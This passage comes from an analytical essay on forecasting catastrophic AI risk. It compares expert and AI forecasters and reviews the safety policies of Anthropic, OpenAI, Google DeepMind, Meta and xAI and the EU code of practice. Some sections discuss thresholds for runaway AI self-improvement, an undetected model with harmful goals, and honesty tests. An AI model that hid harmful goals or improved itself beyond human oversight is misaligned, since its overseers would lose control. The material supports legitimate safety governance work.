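Oddly, the experts' estimate was slightly lower if AI could help half of all non-experts make a live virus than if it succeeded on a written test. With 46 people, the difference may be noise. But experts may also have taken success on the test as a sign that AI was advancing much faster than they had thought, and raised their estimates for reasons that had little to do with virology.

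Most of them didn't expect AI to pass the test until after 2030, so an earlier success would have surprised them. Anyone who puts the overall risk at 0.3%, and the risk if AI passes by early 2026 at 1.5%, can give AI at most a 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 20% chance of passing by then. A higher chance would push the overall risk above 0.3%. In April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists on the test. A lab with a trigger at 1% risk would then have had to act.

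### A trial with novices in a laboratory

That summer a nonprofit called Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners do the physical work. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in rebuilding a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and getting cells to produce a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports what 77 forecasters had expected.

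| | Complete all three tasks, internet only | Complete all three tasks, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the groups were about equal in size, roughly five people succeeded without AI and four with it. With numbers that small, AI could still have raised the success rate by up to about six percentage points, but not by the 15 points between the two overall medians. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, although the differences between groups of forecasters were too noisy to be conclusive.

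Experts therefore underestimated AI on the written test and overestimated it in the laboratory. A trigger tied to the virology test would have gone off in 2025, but one tied to this trial would not have.

The second panel also provides a rough check on the first panel's conditional forecast. Before seeing the trial's results, the second panel put the 2028 risk at 0.3%, although o3 had already met the condition under which the first panel had forecast 1.5%. The second panel's question was also slightly broader, since it counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The panels were made up of different people, and some in the second may not have known about o3. But a lab that had written 1.5% into a decision rule would have been acting on a figure that similar experts apparently no longer believed once the condition was met. Conditional forecasts may therefore need to be updated when their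 conditions are met.

Learning the trial's results lowered the panel's median estimate of the outbreak risk only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

### Who has been right about AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity, including many questions about the near future. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Four of these questions were about AI benchmarks, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely.

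| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually captured, so the forecasters weren't sceptical about technology in general. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy substantially, but the median still wasn't clearly more accurate than a simple extrapolation of past trends.

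Superforecasters did worse than specialists at forecasting AI benchmarks but apparently better at forecasting the laboratory trial. A regulator choosing a panel can't just pick the group with the better overall record, since that record may come from a different kind of question than the panel will face.

More recent benchmark forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter, who made predictions for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was not especially sceptical about AI progress. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for a set of machine-learning research problems and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. The medians were seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points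 too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Some forecasters had expected labs to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because they would attract scrutiny.

Their forecasts of AI's effects in the world were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. Epoch AI thinks this and the institute's biological study suggest that people underestimate how much AI helps non-experts, but the laboratory trial casts doubt on that. The biological study found that experts underestimated test scores, and a company may raise its risk rating as a precaution before anyone has measured how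 much its models help.

### Choosing what to ask

People who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 can't wait until then to find out who is right. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for earlier events that would change people's minds. They asked 21 specialists and three superforecasters how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, and then which events, each at least 10% likely, would change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view.

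The researchers used this to calculate each question's value of information, which depends on how far a forecaster expects her estimate to move when she learns the answer. In a simplified version of the calculation, suppose a forecaster puts the long-run risk at 10%. Some event has a 20% chance of happening, and her estimate would rise to 26% if it did and fall to 6% if it didn't. Her average shift is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.4 percentage points. If an event would raise her estimate to 60% but had only a 1% chance of happening, her average shift would be only about one point, because the event probably won't happen.

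Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The most informative of all the questions, about AI causing large-scale deaths and a failed response to them, still reached only 6.3% of the maximum possible value.

A popular question about restrictions on compute reached 0.13%. Restrictions might still lower the risk, but governments are most likely to impose them after something alarming has happened, which would suggest that the risk is higher. In a forecast, the two effects can cancel out.

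The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the specialists also cared about whether AI systems had the right goals. If that difference is real, superforecasters would tend to warn of danger only after serious harm had occurred. The samples are too small to confirm the difference, and every specialist was already worried about AI while every superforecaster was fairly sceptical. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast extinction conditional on four of the most informative events, but the series doesn't end until 2100.

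In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, specialists worried about AI gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters gave 0.12%. If a forecast of 1% or more on that question required a pause, the choice of panel would determine whether training paused. Track records don't show which group is right, because participants' accuracy on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk.

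The wording of a question can mislead as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who will answer questions about AI for three years. One question asked them to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of progress. The institute first presented the predicted share choosing "rapid progress", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected this after critics objected. The two can differ widely. If everyone is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", the probability that most of the panel will choose it is zero. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that it asked the panel in 2026 to update its answers to a question from the first survey. Repeated answers could show whether people revise their forecasts as much as their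 earlier conditional answers implied.

### Forecasts about policies and pauses

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute asked forecasters directly about government policies and agreements between labs. The institute is a nonprofit whose open letter had just called for a six-month pause in AI development. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists met for two days, and typically five or six of them answered each question. One question was how controls on AI hardware would affect the number of companies or governments close to the leading edge in 2030. The median forecast for the chance of more than ten was 51% in one case and 68% in the other.

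This is the right form for a decision because it compares two actions. But half a dozen people are too few to establish a 17-point difference, and the number of competitors is not a close measure of harm. The participants also wrote a story in which a disaster, rather than a forecast, leads the world's governments to pause. It begins when terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians across several countries, and it ends with a treaty against training runs above 10^28 operations.

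Forecasters thought a voluntary pause very unlikely. In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), 85 people gave a 2.5% chance that at least one of the three companies would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. None appears to have done so by the deadline. A question about harm conditional on such a pause would, by that forecast, have had a one in 40 chance of resolving. On a related question still open in late 2025, users gave a 51% chance that somebody would release a frontier model in 2029 without outside tests for dangerous capabilities.

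### How good AI forecasters are

Abaluck's scheme depends on AI systems that forecast at least as well as the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, still trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presented a system whose results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters.

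Abaluck reanalysed the data in June 2026. Superforecasters had answered ForecastBench questions only once, in July 2024, so he linked that round to later ones through two models that overlapped for several months. To avoid selecting models that were just lucky, he picked each round's best model using only the models' earlier results. He found that the models had clearly improved since 2024 but had not caught up with the superforecasters.

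In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, a more favourable result than Abaluck's. These entrants could search for news, combine several models and train specially for the task, which may explain part of the difference. The institute warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

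In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and revise as news arrives. The company also complained that nobody had explored whether the top AI systems forecast independently or mostly repeat market prices. The answers of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

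*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with how each would have scored by copying the price it was shown. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus used the benchmark's index, on which always answering 50% scores 50 and copying the price scores about 71. The institute's baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

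The last figure is the most worrying for a training decision, because there will usually be no market price for what an unreleased model can do. The best entrants are more complex than the baseline models and may cope better without a price. But the baseline models barely beat chance on questions much more ordinary than whether a training run will end in disaster. Evaluators inside a lab would have private records instead of a price, but nobody has shown how much those would help.

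AI systems have also done well in contests against people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a regulator that combined many evaluators without first finding the good ones could lose most of the advantage the good ones offer.

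*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot called laertes was leading the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in late August 2026, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, Metaculus's own bot had come 37th. Luck affects the standings in any single contest, but these results and the others make it hard to argue that the best AI systems are much worse than good human forecasters on ordinary questions.

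### Checking forecasts that will never resolve

These contests mostly reward predictions of what will happen. A lab needs two forecasts, one of what will happen if it continues training and one of what will happen if it pauses. At most one of them will resolve, but the lab can still check whether they are consistent with each other.

Suppose an evaluator forecasts an 8% risk of harm if the lab continues training and 2% if it pauses, and thinks the lab equally likely to do either. The overall risk must then be 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 2% = 5%. If the evaluator answers 7% when asked for the overall risk, at least one of its four figures is wrong, and the lab can tell without waiting to see whether harm occurs. The lab can also compare forecasts for different periods, since the risk of a disaster within six months can't exceed the risk of the same disaster within twelve, or reword a question and see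 whether the answer changes. An AI evaluator can answer thousands of such questions in an afternoon, far more than a human panel would be willing to answer.

Passing these checks is necessary for accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. For example, an evaluator that gives every disaster a 0.1% probability, whatever the lab does, is consistent. The checks also don't remove selection bias.

### Ordinary accuracy and catastrophes

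A good record on everyday questions is also weak evidence of accuracy about disasters. If the yearly risk of a disaster were 3% and each year were independent, there would still be about a 5% chance of no disaster in 100 years (0.97^100 = 0.048). A century without a disaster would therefore only just rule out a 3% risk at the usual 5% significance level. Ruling out the biological study's 1.5% would take about 200 years. A single year without a disaster barely helps distinguish a 1.5% risk from a 0.3% risk, because the chance of such a year is 98.5% under the first and 99.7% under the second.

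Forecasters can also score well using methods that are useless for predicting disasters. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. That rule would never predict a catastrophe, but its forecasts about catastrophes would all be correct until the first one occurred.

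Abaluck accepts that someone has to validate his evaluators first, and some of the tests he suggests are more relevant to the danger than forecasting release dates. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview the code for training a small neural network and asked it to speed up the training. It achieved about a 52-fold speed-up, where a skilled person manages fourfold. Evaluators could forecast how well the next model will do on larger versions of this task, which is relevant to whether AI could soon improve itself without people. Accurate forecasts would justify more trust in the evaluators' predictions of AI research ability, but the lab would still need someone to judge how likely that ability is to lead to catastrophe.

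### From a test result to expected harm

Risk models are meant to break that last judgement into parts. A model of biological terrorism might multiply the number of people who try to make a weapon each year, the share who get useful help from AI, the share of those people who succeed, and the chance that a release grows into an epidemic. Tests can inform the third figure, but experts have to estimate most of the others. The Forecasting Research Institute helped run a survey for the report *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

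Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine repeating the laboratory trial with newer models, and to give the yearly risk of an outbreak for each possible result. The median risk was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. Each extra percentage point of success therefore added about 0.02 percentage points to the risk. The forecasters expected the success rate to rise from 7% in 2026 to 11% in 2030, which at that rate would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

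A lab could run such a trial on a finished model and use the line to estimate the risk, which makes this one of the few usable links between a measurement and the risk of catastrophe. But the line shows only the median forecast. Before anyone saw the trial's results, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The forecasts were notably closer together in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so the convergence may not mean that they had become more accurate.

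Ranges this wide are normal when a model multiplies several uncertain figures. Suppose experts know each of the four figures in the terrorism example only to within a tenfold range. If their errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the combined range is 10^√4, or 100-fold. A central estimate of 0.3% would then range from 0.03% to 3%, which includes a trigger at 1%. If the errors all go in the same direction, perhaps because the experts read the same papers, the range could approach 10,000-fold.

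Risk models are more reliable for comparing risks than for estimating their absolute level. If a safeguard halves the share of attackers who succeed and changes nothing else, it halves the risk, whether the risk started at 0.03% or 3%. A lab can therefore use such a model to choose between two safeguards that cost the same. Deciding whether to pause is harder because the harm avoided depends on the starting level, and a pause that is clearly justified at 3% may not be at 0.03%.

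## What company policies and the EU code require labs to forecast

Several labs have written safety policies, and most of them have signed the European Union's code of practice. These documents can require a lab to forecast a future model's capabilities, test its existing models, or act on the results. Most of the detailed requirements concern testing. Some documents also call for forecasts, but almost never for probabilities, and they rarely specify what a lab must do if a forecast is worrying.

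### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, built a forecast into its testing schedule. Staff had to retest a model whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and they had to design the tests so that a model that passed should stay below the dangerous level even after a sixfold increase. The difference was a buffer meant to ensure that the next tests came in time. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, it grows fourfold in about seven and a half months and sixfold in almost ten, which would have left Anthropic about two months between the point when a retest was due and the end of the buffer.

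The buffer required staff to predict how a model with six times the effective compute would perform, which they couldn't do with confidence. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but expected it might need quantitative predictions later.

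The second version, in October 2024, dropped the sixfold figure. It called for "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. It also lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, because quarterly testing had left staff too little time to improve their methods. Forecasts of frontier models' test scores often miss by ten percentage points, so Anthropic had good reason to doubt its sixfold margin. But an informal estimate is much harder for outsiders to check, and the change came shortly before reinforcement learning made progress less smooth.

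### The end of the pause commitment

The early versions also committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The third version, of February 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

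Anthropic mainly argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does, so a lone pause could raise it. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

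Anthropic (2026) also gives practical reasons for the rewrite. It describes a "zone of ambiguity" around its capability thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Some of the safeguards for later levels also looked impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had judged its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic decided against redefining the later levels to make compliance easy, because it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

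There are two good objections to the collective-action argument. First, the old commitment had worked at the one level where Anthropic had to apply it. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop filters against biological and chemical misuse, which it switched on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted similar policies within months of the first version. Second, a promise to pause is supposed to bind a company when pausing would put it at a disadvantage, which is when rivals are close behind. If Anthropic can set the promise aside because rivals are close, the promise will rarely apply.

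Anthropic could have met the concern about rivals with a narrower change, by keeping the duty to pause and suspending it on evidence that a careless competitor would take its place. Instead it removed the general duty and kept one only for when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. When nobody knows how far ahead the company is, the narrower change would lead to a pause, while the current policy allows training to continue. The argument also depends on how the risks of pausing alone compare with those of continuing, and neither the policy nor the post estimates either risk.

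In Anthropic's defence, a promise that a company expects to break is worth little, and it is better to withdraw it openly before having to keep it. Under the April 2026 revision, the company can still pause whenever it chooses. In November it delayed a model's release by six weeks to strengthen safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei writes that the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But these statements describe what Anthropic might do, and outsiders can't use them to predict when it would pause.

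### A threshold that a forecast can cross

The policy's threshold for automated AI research is unusual because Anthropic can meet it on the basis of a forecast. Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. For the second condition, version 3.4 (July 2026) requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress if it continues.

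The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. The policy's example of a doubling starts from a year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81 times rather than 18.

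If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient in the year, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Researchers would have to speed up by more than threefold, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes about nine times as much research labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten once the easier ideas have been used up.

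Under the same model, a lab whose researchers became twice as productive would see effective compute grow about 14 times in a year, far short of 81. Surveys that ask staff how much faster they work therefore don't directly measure the threshold. Anthropic staff informally report working about 12 times faster, which fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

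In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold isn't met if AI research tools only keep progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have slowed by half. AI would have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been without AI, but the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress might stay steady.

The word "expect" makes the threshold more useful as a warning. Benchmark scores reflect research done months earlier, so a lab that waits for them will learn of an acceleration late. But the policy doesn't specify how likely a doubling must be to count as expected. A researcher who considers 55% enough and one who requires 90% could reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

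### Anthropic meets the threshold

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic reported in a share-offering document that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the document. In the first, in October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In the November version, Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. On November 9, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future progress.

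Observed progress alone would not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In August the company had put the acceleration at less than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of the report. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

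*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's later estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The interval's midpoint on a logarithmic scale is almost exactly 2, so the estimate gives roughly even odds that the true figure is above or below double. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the confidential material, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

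Outsiders can't check the forecast behind Anthropic's decision. The company gave METR its forecasts of a future model's results, then had them removed from the public report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research would be dangerous. But Anthropic could have published the probability it gave to a doubling and the date by which it expected one, which would have let others score the forecast later without helping competitors much.

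Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. It plans to complete ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for threats, systematically test its models' goals, and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. It had already launched the security projects by April. The main new obligation is outside review, which the policy requires when a risk report covers a model over the threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk.

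### When Anthropic has to wait

The rewritten policy still requires Anthropic to delay in one case. The requirement applies if the company has developed, or "will imminently develop", a model over the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The requirement ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

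This rule requires two forecasts, one about Anthropic's next model and one about its rivals' models. The forecast about rivals is harder. If Anthropic has four competitors, and each independently has a 20% chance of developing such a model within six months, the probability that none of them does is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Anthropic would probably be ahead of any given rival but far from having clear evidence that it was ahead of all four. The rule is likely to apply only to a company with an enormous lead, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell.

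Under a second commitment, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. This requires fewer predictions than the first commitment but a great deal of knowledge about other companies' security. If even one rival is careless or secretive, neither commitment requires a delay.

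### What a Risk Report contains

Anthropic has replaced its old pause commitment with a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report must cover how models might cause a catastrophe, the test results, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why the company believes the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, it must compare its current and future models with theirs, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report.

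The comparison with competitors requires some forecasting, but the policy doesn't ask for numbers. Two of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, are that an undetected model with severely harmful goals across many settings is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a model exists. If the first phrase means 1% and the second 70%, the chance of having such a model and failing to stop it is 0.3%. If they mean 10% and 55%, which are also reasonable readings, the chance is 4.5%. A regulator whose threshold for a pause was 1% couldn't tell from the report whether the risk exceeded it.

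Outside reviewers can at least point out weak reasoning. METR (2026) concluded that the automated-research section of the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its models, but the sample was small and the questions were coarse, and METR had previously found that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR also thought Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate the work. By November, Anthropic had based its own decision on that possibility.

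A six-month interval between reports may also be too long. At the doubled rate in the policy's example, effective compute grows ninefold in that time, as much as it normally would in a year. The policy partly addresses this by requiring a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks.

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on December 2. It plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

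### OpenAI's move from forecasts to measurements

Forecasting had a larger role in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from December 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness team had to forecast risks as well as test for them, and report regularly to an internal advisory group so that the company could plan ahead. Some duties to act also depended on forecasts. If OpenAI forecast that a model would reach the "critical" level, it had to have enough safeguards ready by the time the model got there. This is close to a forecast trigger, but it didn't specify a probability, so it was unclear whether a 10% chance of reaching the level, or even a 90% chance, would count.

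The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, relies more on measurement. It sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and OpenAI promises not to deploy a model over a threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. One sign of the critical level for self-improvement is that OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. The framework calls this a lagging indicator. Anthropic's threshold is met as soon as the company expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so the same acceleration would cross Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's.

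At the critical level, OpenAI's duty to act is stronger than Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the 2025 version left those standards unwritten. Read literally, the requirement would let OpenAI resume development once it had specified the safeguards and standards, even if it had not yet implemented them. Nathan Calvin, quoted in Fortune, interprets the framework as requiring OpenAI to implement the safeguards before it continues. The halt could last many months longer under his interpretation, because a standard for protecting a model against foreign intelligence services takes much longer to meet than to write.

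Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes some of its duties depend on what rivals do. It may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has really changed, say so publicly, and judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed some of its training after finding preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announces that the company will revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment and to better suit the abilities of future models. The plans concern monitoring, security and evidence that models behave as intended, but they don't require the company to publish forecasts. OpenAI doesn't appear to have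 released the revised framework yet.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (third version, September 2025) handles the gap between tests differently. The company defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. It then runs early-warning tests with a lower alert threshold, set to trigger before the model or its successor reaches a critical level.

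Choosing an alert threshold requires a forecast of how much a model could improve before the next test. Suppose the critical level corresponds to 80% on a test, and the log-odds of the score rise by 2.2 for every tenfold increase in effective compute, as in the earlier example of a lab's dangerous-ability test. If the company tests again after a sixfold increase, the alert threshold has to be a score of 42%. If the log-odds actually rise 30% faster, the threshold has to be 30%. In that case, a model that scored 35% would not trigger an alert set at 42%, and its successor could exceed the critical level before the next test.

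The framework lets the company test more often or lower the alert threshold if progress suggests that the margin is too small. It doesn't require the company to publish an estimate of the margin or of the chance that it will prove too small. When a model sets off an alert, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. After Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, the company tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards, so a false alarm would have done little harm.

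Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presents its safeguards partly as recommendations for the industry, because they may achieve little if other developers don't match them.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes rather than general capabilities. The company describes a scenario, such as an attacker using AI to carry out a major cyberattack, and asks whether its model would uniquely enable it. If it would, and Meta can't reduce the risk, development is supposed to stop. This causal test excludes harm that would have happened without the model, but it also weakens the duty to stop as rival models improve, because neither of two equally dangerous models uniquely enables an attack.

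xAI's risk framework of August 2025 uses numbers, though they aren't forecasts. The company aims for its deployed systems to answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted requests about dangerous subjects, and to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a particular honesty test. Anyone with access to the system and the questions can check these figures. They describe a finished model on a fixed test, however, and can't tell xAI whether to start its next training run.

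### The European duty to estimate a date

The clearest duty to forecast is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

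A company that signs the safety chapter must divide each major risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its current models have not reached. Measure 1.1(2)(c) requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and forecasts that several companies produce together. The company must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

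Suppose a lab's models have reached the second tier for cyberattacks. The lab could estimate that a later model will exceed that tier "between mid-2027 and mid-2028", or give a 25% chance by June 2027 and a 60% chance by December. Both answers would satisfy the measure, but only the second can be scored. If the model arrived in March 2027, the first answer would be wrong, but readers wouldn't know how confident the lab had been in it.

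These estimates are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe because they should resolve within a year or two. Five companies estimating dates for four risks would produce 20 forecasts at a time, enough to show within a few years whether labs tend to be surprised by their own models. But the companies also decide when a model has exceeded a tier, so they would be grading their own forecasts unless an outside evaluator decided instead.

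The estimates are not conditional on an action, so a regulator can't use them to judge what a pause would change. The regulator could ask for two dates, one for the current plan and one without the next frontier training run. If the dates were only a month apart, cancelling that run would achieve little.

According to the European Commission, a meeting in March 2026 discussed pooling these estimates across companies. A pooled forecast would help answer how close rivals are, a question that both Anthropic and OpenAI have made central. But the method of pooling matters. If each of three companies has a 30% chance of crossing a tier within a year, the average is 30%, but the chance that at least one of them crosses is 66% if their outcomes are independent. The 66% figure is the relevant one because safeguards for society have to be ready by the time the first company crosses.

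Pooling the estimates also requires common definitions, because companies set their own tiers and one company's third tier may be another's second. Companies would also have reasons to distort their estimates, since an early date could impress investors, alarm regulators and lead rivals to speed up. An independent body could collect the estimates in confidence and publish only the combined result. This would protect commercial secrets and still provide a forecast on which the companies could be scored.

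### From a date to an action

The code doesn't tie a pause to the estimated date. Under a separate measure, a company may proceed with development, release or use only if it judges the risk acceptable. The company must also act if it can reasonably foresee the risk soon becoming unacceptable, by adding safeguards or, where necessary, restricting or withdrawing the model. Like a forecast trigger, this makes expected danger a reason to act, but the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code doesn't define "soon" or specify a probability.

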